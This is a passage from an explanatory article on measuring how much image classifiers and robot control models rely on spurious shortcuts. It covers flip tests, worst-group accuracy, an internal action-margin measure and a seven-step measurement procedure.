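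A high correlation alone doesn't prove that flips measure a particular shortcut. In the multiple-choice study, Ok and colleagues planted no cue, yet found a rank correlation of −0.95 between flip rate and accuracy across 41 language models and 12 benchmarks. The upper bound on flips accounts for part of this correlation, but the correlation persisted where the bound didn't limit the flip rate. Less capable models are often less certain, and almost any disturbance can change an uncertain answer.

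The more specific evidence comes from a shortcut that the network couldn't learn, a watermark that Mohammad and Younis made too small to be useful. Changing it flipped only 8% of an ordinary network's answers about ships. They repeated the experiment with cars and three planted cues.

| Cue on cars | Alignment rate in training | Ordinary training: worst group | Ordinary training: flips | Balanced head: worst group | Balanced head: flips |
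|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of painted parts | 0.95 | 9% | 82% | 72% | 8% |
| Background colour | 0.90 | 47% | 30% | 82% | 5% |
| Corner watermark | 0.85 | 74% | 5% | 84% | 2% |

The flip rate fell as the cue weakened, as expected. The cues also differed in size and opacity, so we can't attribute the decline to the alignment rate alone. The two scores start to diverge in the last row, where a worst-group accuracy of 74% could suggest moderate reliance on the watermark. If the watermark had caused all the errors, the formula above would give a flip rate of 15%. The measured rate was 5%, so most of those errors probably had another cause.

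The researchers used the same kind of hull swap to plant the shortcut and to measure it, so the test could be circular. To check, they repeated it for one pair of hulls with a third hull, from a type of ship absent from the training data. Flips fell from 23% with ordinary training to 12% with a balanced head, compared with a fall from 79% to 8% for the familiar hulls. The effect is in the same direction but much weaker, as one would expect for a hull that was never associated with either class.

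### Robots that follow the camera angle

Internal measures can also agree with behaviour. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) studied models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. In training, each of two tasks always came with its own camera angle, so a model could ignore the instruction and recognise the task by the view. The test paired each instruction with the other task's view. The shortcut rate is the share of these test episodes in which the robot attempts the task that the view accompanied in training.

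Their internal measure, the action margin, needs no robot movements. Let h be the model's internal state just before it produces an action in a crossed case. Let c_task be the average state for the familiar pairing with the same instruction, and c_view the average for the familiar pairing with the same view. Then

$$m = \frac{\lVert h-c_{\text{task}}\rVert - \lVert h-c_{\text{view}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{view}}\rVert}.$$

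If h is 8 units from the first average and 4 from the second, and the averages are 10 apart, m is 0.4. A positive value means the state is closer to the average for the wrong task. The action margin and the shortcut rate ranked the 21 cases (seven models, each tested at three sizes of difference between the camera angles) similarly, with a Kendall's τ of 0.83.

Ranking by the accuracy gap would have put some of these robots in a different order. The table gives averages over three training runs at the largest difference in angle.

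| Model | Success, familiar pairs | Success, crossed pairs | Gap | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 52 points | 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 33 points | 45% |
| π₀ | 70% | 0% | 70 points | 99% |

SmolVLA has a larger gap than SmolVLA-V1, but it never attempted the wrong task. It failed while attempting the right one, so the gap overstates how often it followed the view. However, counting only wrong-task attempts may understate the view's influence. When Gerigk and colleagues trained SmolVLA with a method that makes the task harder to recognise from the image, its success on crossed pairs rose from 10% to 73%. The unfamiliar pairing had apparently disrupted the robot's movements without making it attempt the other task.

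The same training method cut π₀'s shortcut rate from 99% to zero, yet new linear probes could still decode the task from the image features. Another internal measure, language share, disagreed with behaviour more seriously. It compares how far the instruction and the view each move the internal state. A penalty on attention to the image pushed language share above 90% in every model tested, but π₀ still attempted the wrong task in 68% of crossed episodes. An internal measure that tracks behaviour in ordinarily trained models may stop doing so when training acts directly on the internals.

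### A measurement procedure

An experimenter who controls the shortcut can combine the scores in the following order.

1. Confirm that the model can learn the cue, for example by training a network on data where only the cue predicts the label. Otherwise a low flip rate may mean no more than it did for the tiny watermark. A simple cue is the safer choice. In the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, networks relied almost exclusively on cues such as background brightness.

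2. Train a clean twin on the same amount of data. Its worst-group accuracy shows how hard the groups are without the shortcut, and its flip rate shows how many answers change for reasons other than a learned link between cue and label.

3. Plant the cue at several strengths and, unlike in the test with cars, change only one property at a time, preferably the alignment rate. A score that measures reliance should generally rise with the strength of the cue.

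4. Report accuracy and the number of examples for every group, using data that the model hasn't seen. The *Reproducibility study* shows why this matters: its networks often scored 100% on the rare groups in the training set, which they had memorised, and did poorly on the same groups in the test set. Subtract within each label, and use a and c to work out which flip rates are possible.

5. Run flip tests on all inputs, and report flips toward the shortcut and away from it separately. Add a control edit that shouldn't matter, as Basu and Chakraborty did. Matched pairs also make the accuracy difference more precise. For model A, 400 pairs give a difference of exactly zero, while separate sets of 400 aligned and 400 conflicting pictures give a standard error of 2.1 points. If edits are expensive, a screen like that of Ravuru and Srivastava can reduce their number, but it would discard a cue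 that acts as the square does in model D.

6. Use internal tests for questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether the backbone still encodes the cue and might pass it to a new head, or at which layer the cue takes effect. If an internal score is to replace a flip test, check first that the two agree on models where both are available, and check again after any change to the training method.

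7. Repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run. When Gerigk and colleagues applied their remedy to the robot model π₀.₅, it worked for two seeds, while the third kept a shortcut rate of about 90%. The average of 28% describes none of the three runs, so report each one. If a remedy fails in a third of runs, three seeds will miss the failure 30% of the time, and ten seeds about 2% of the time.
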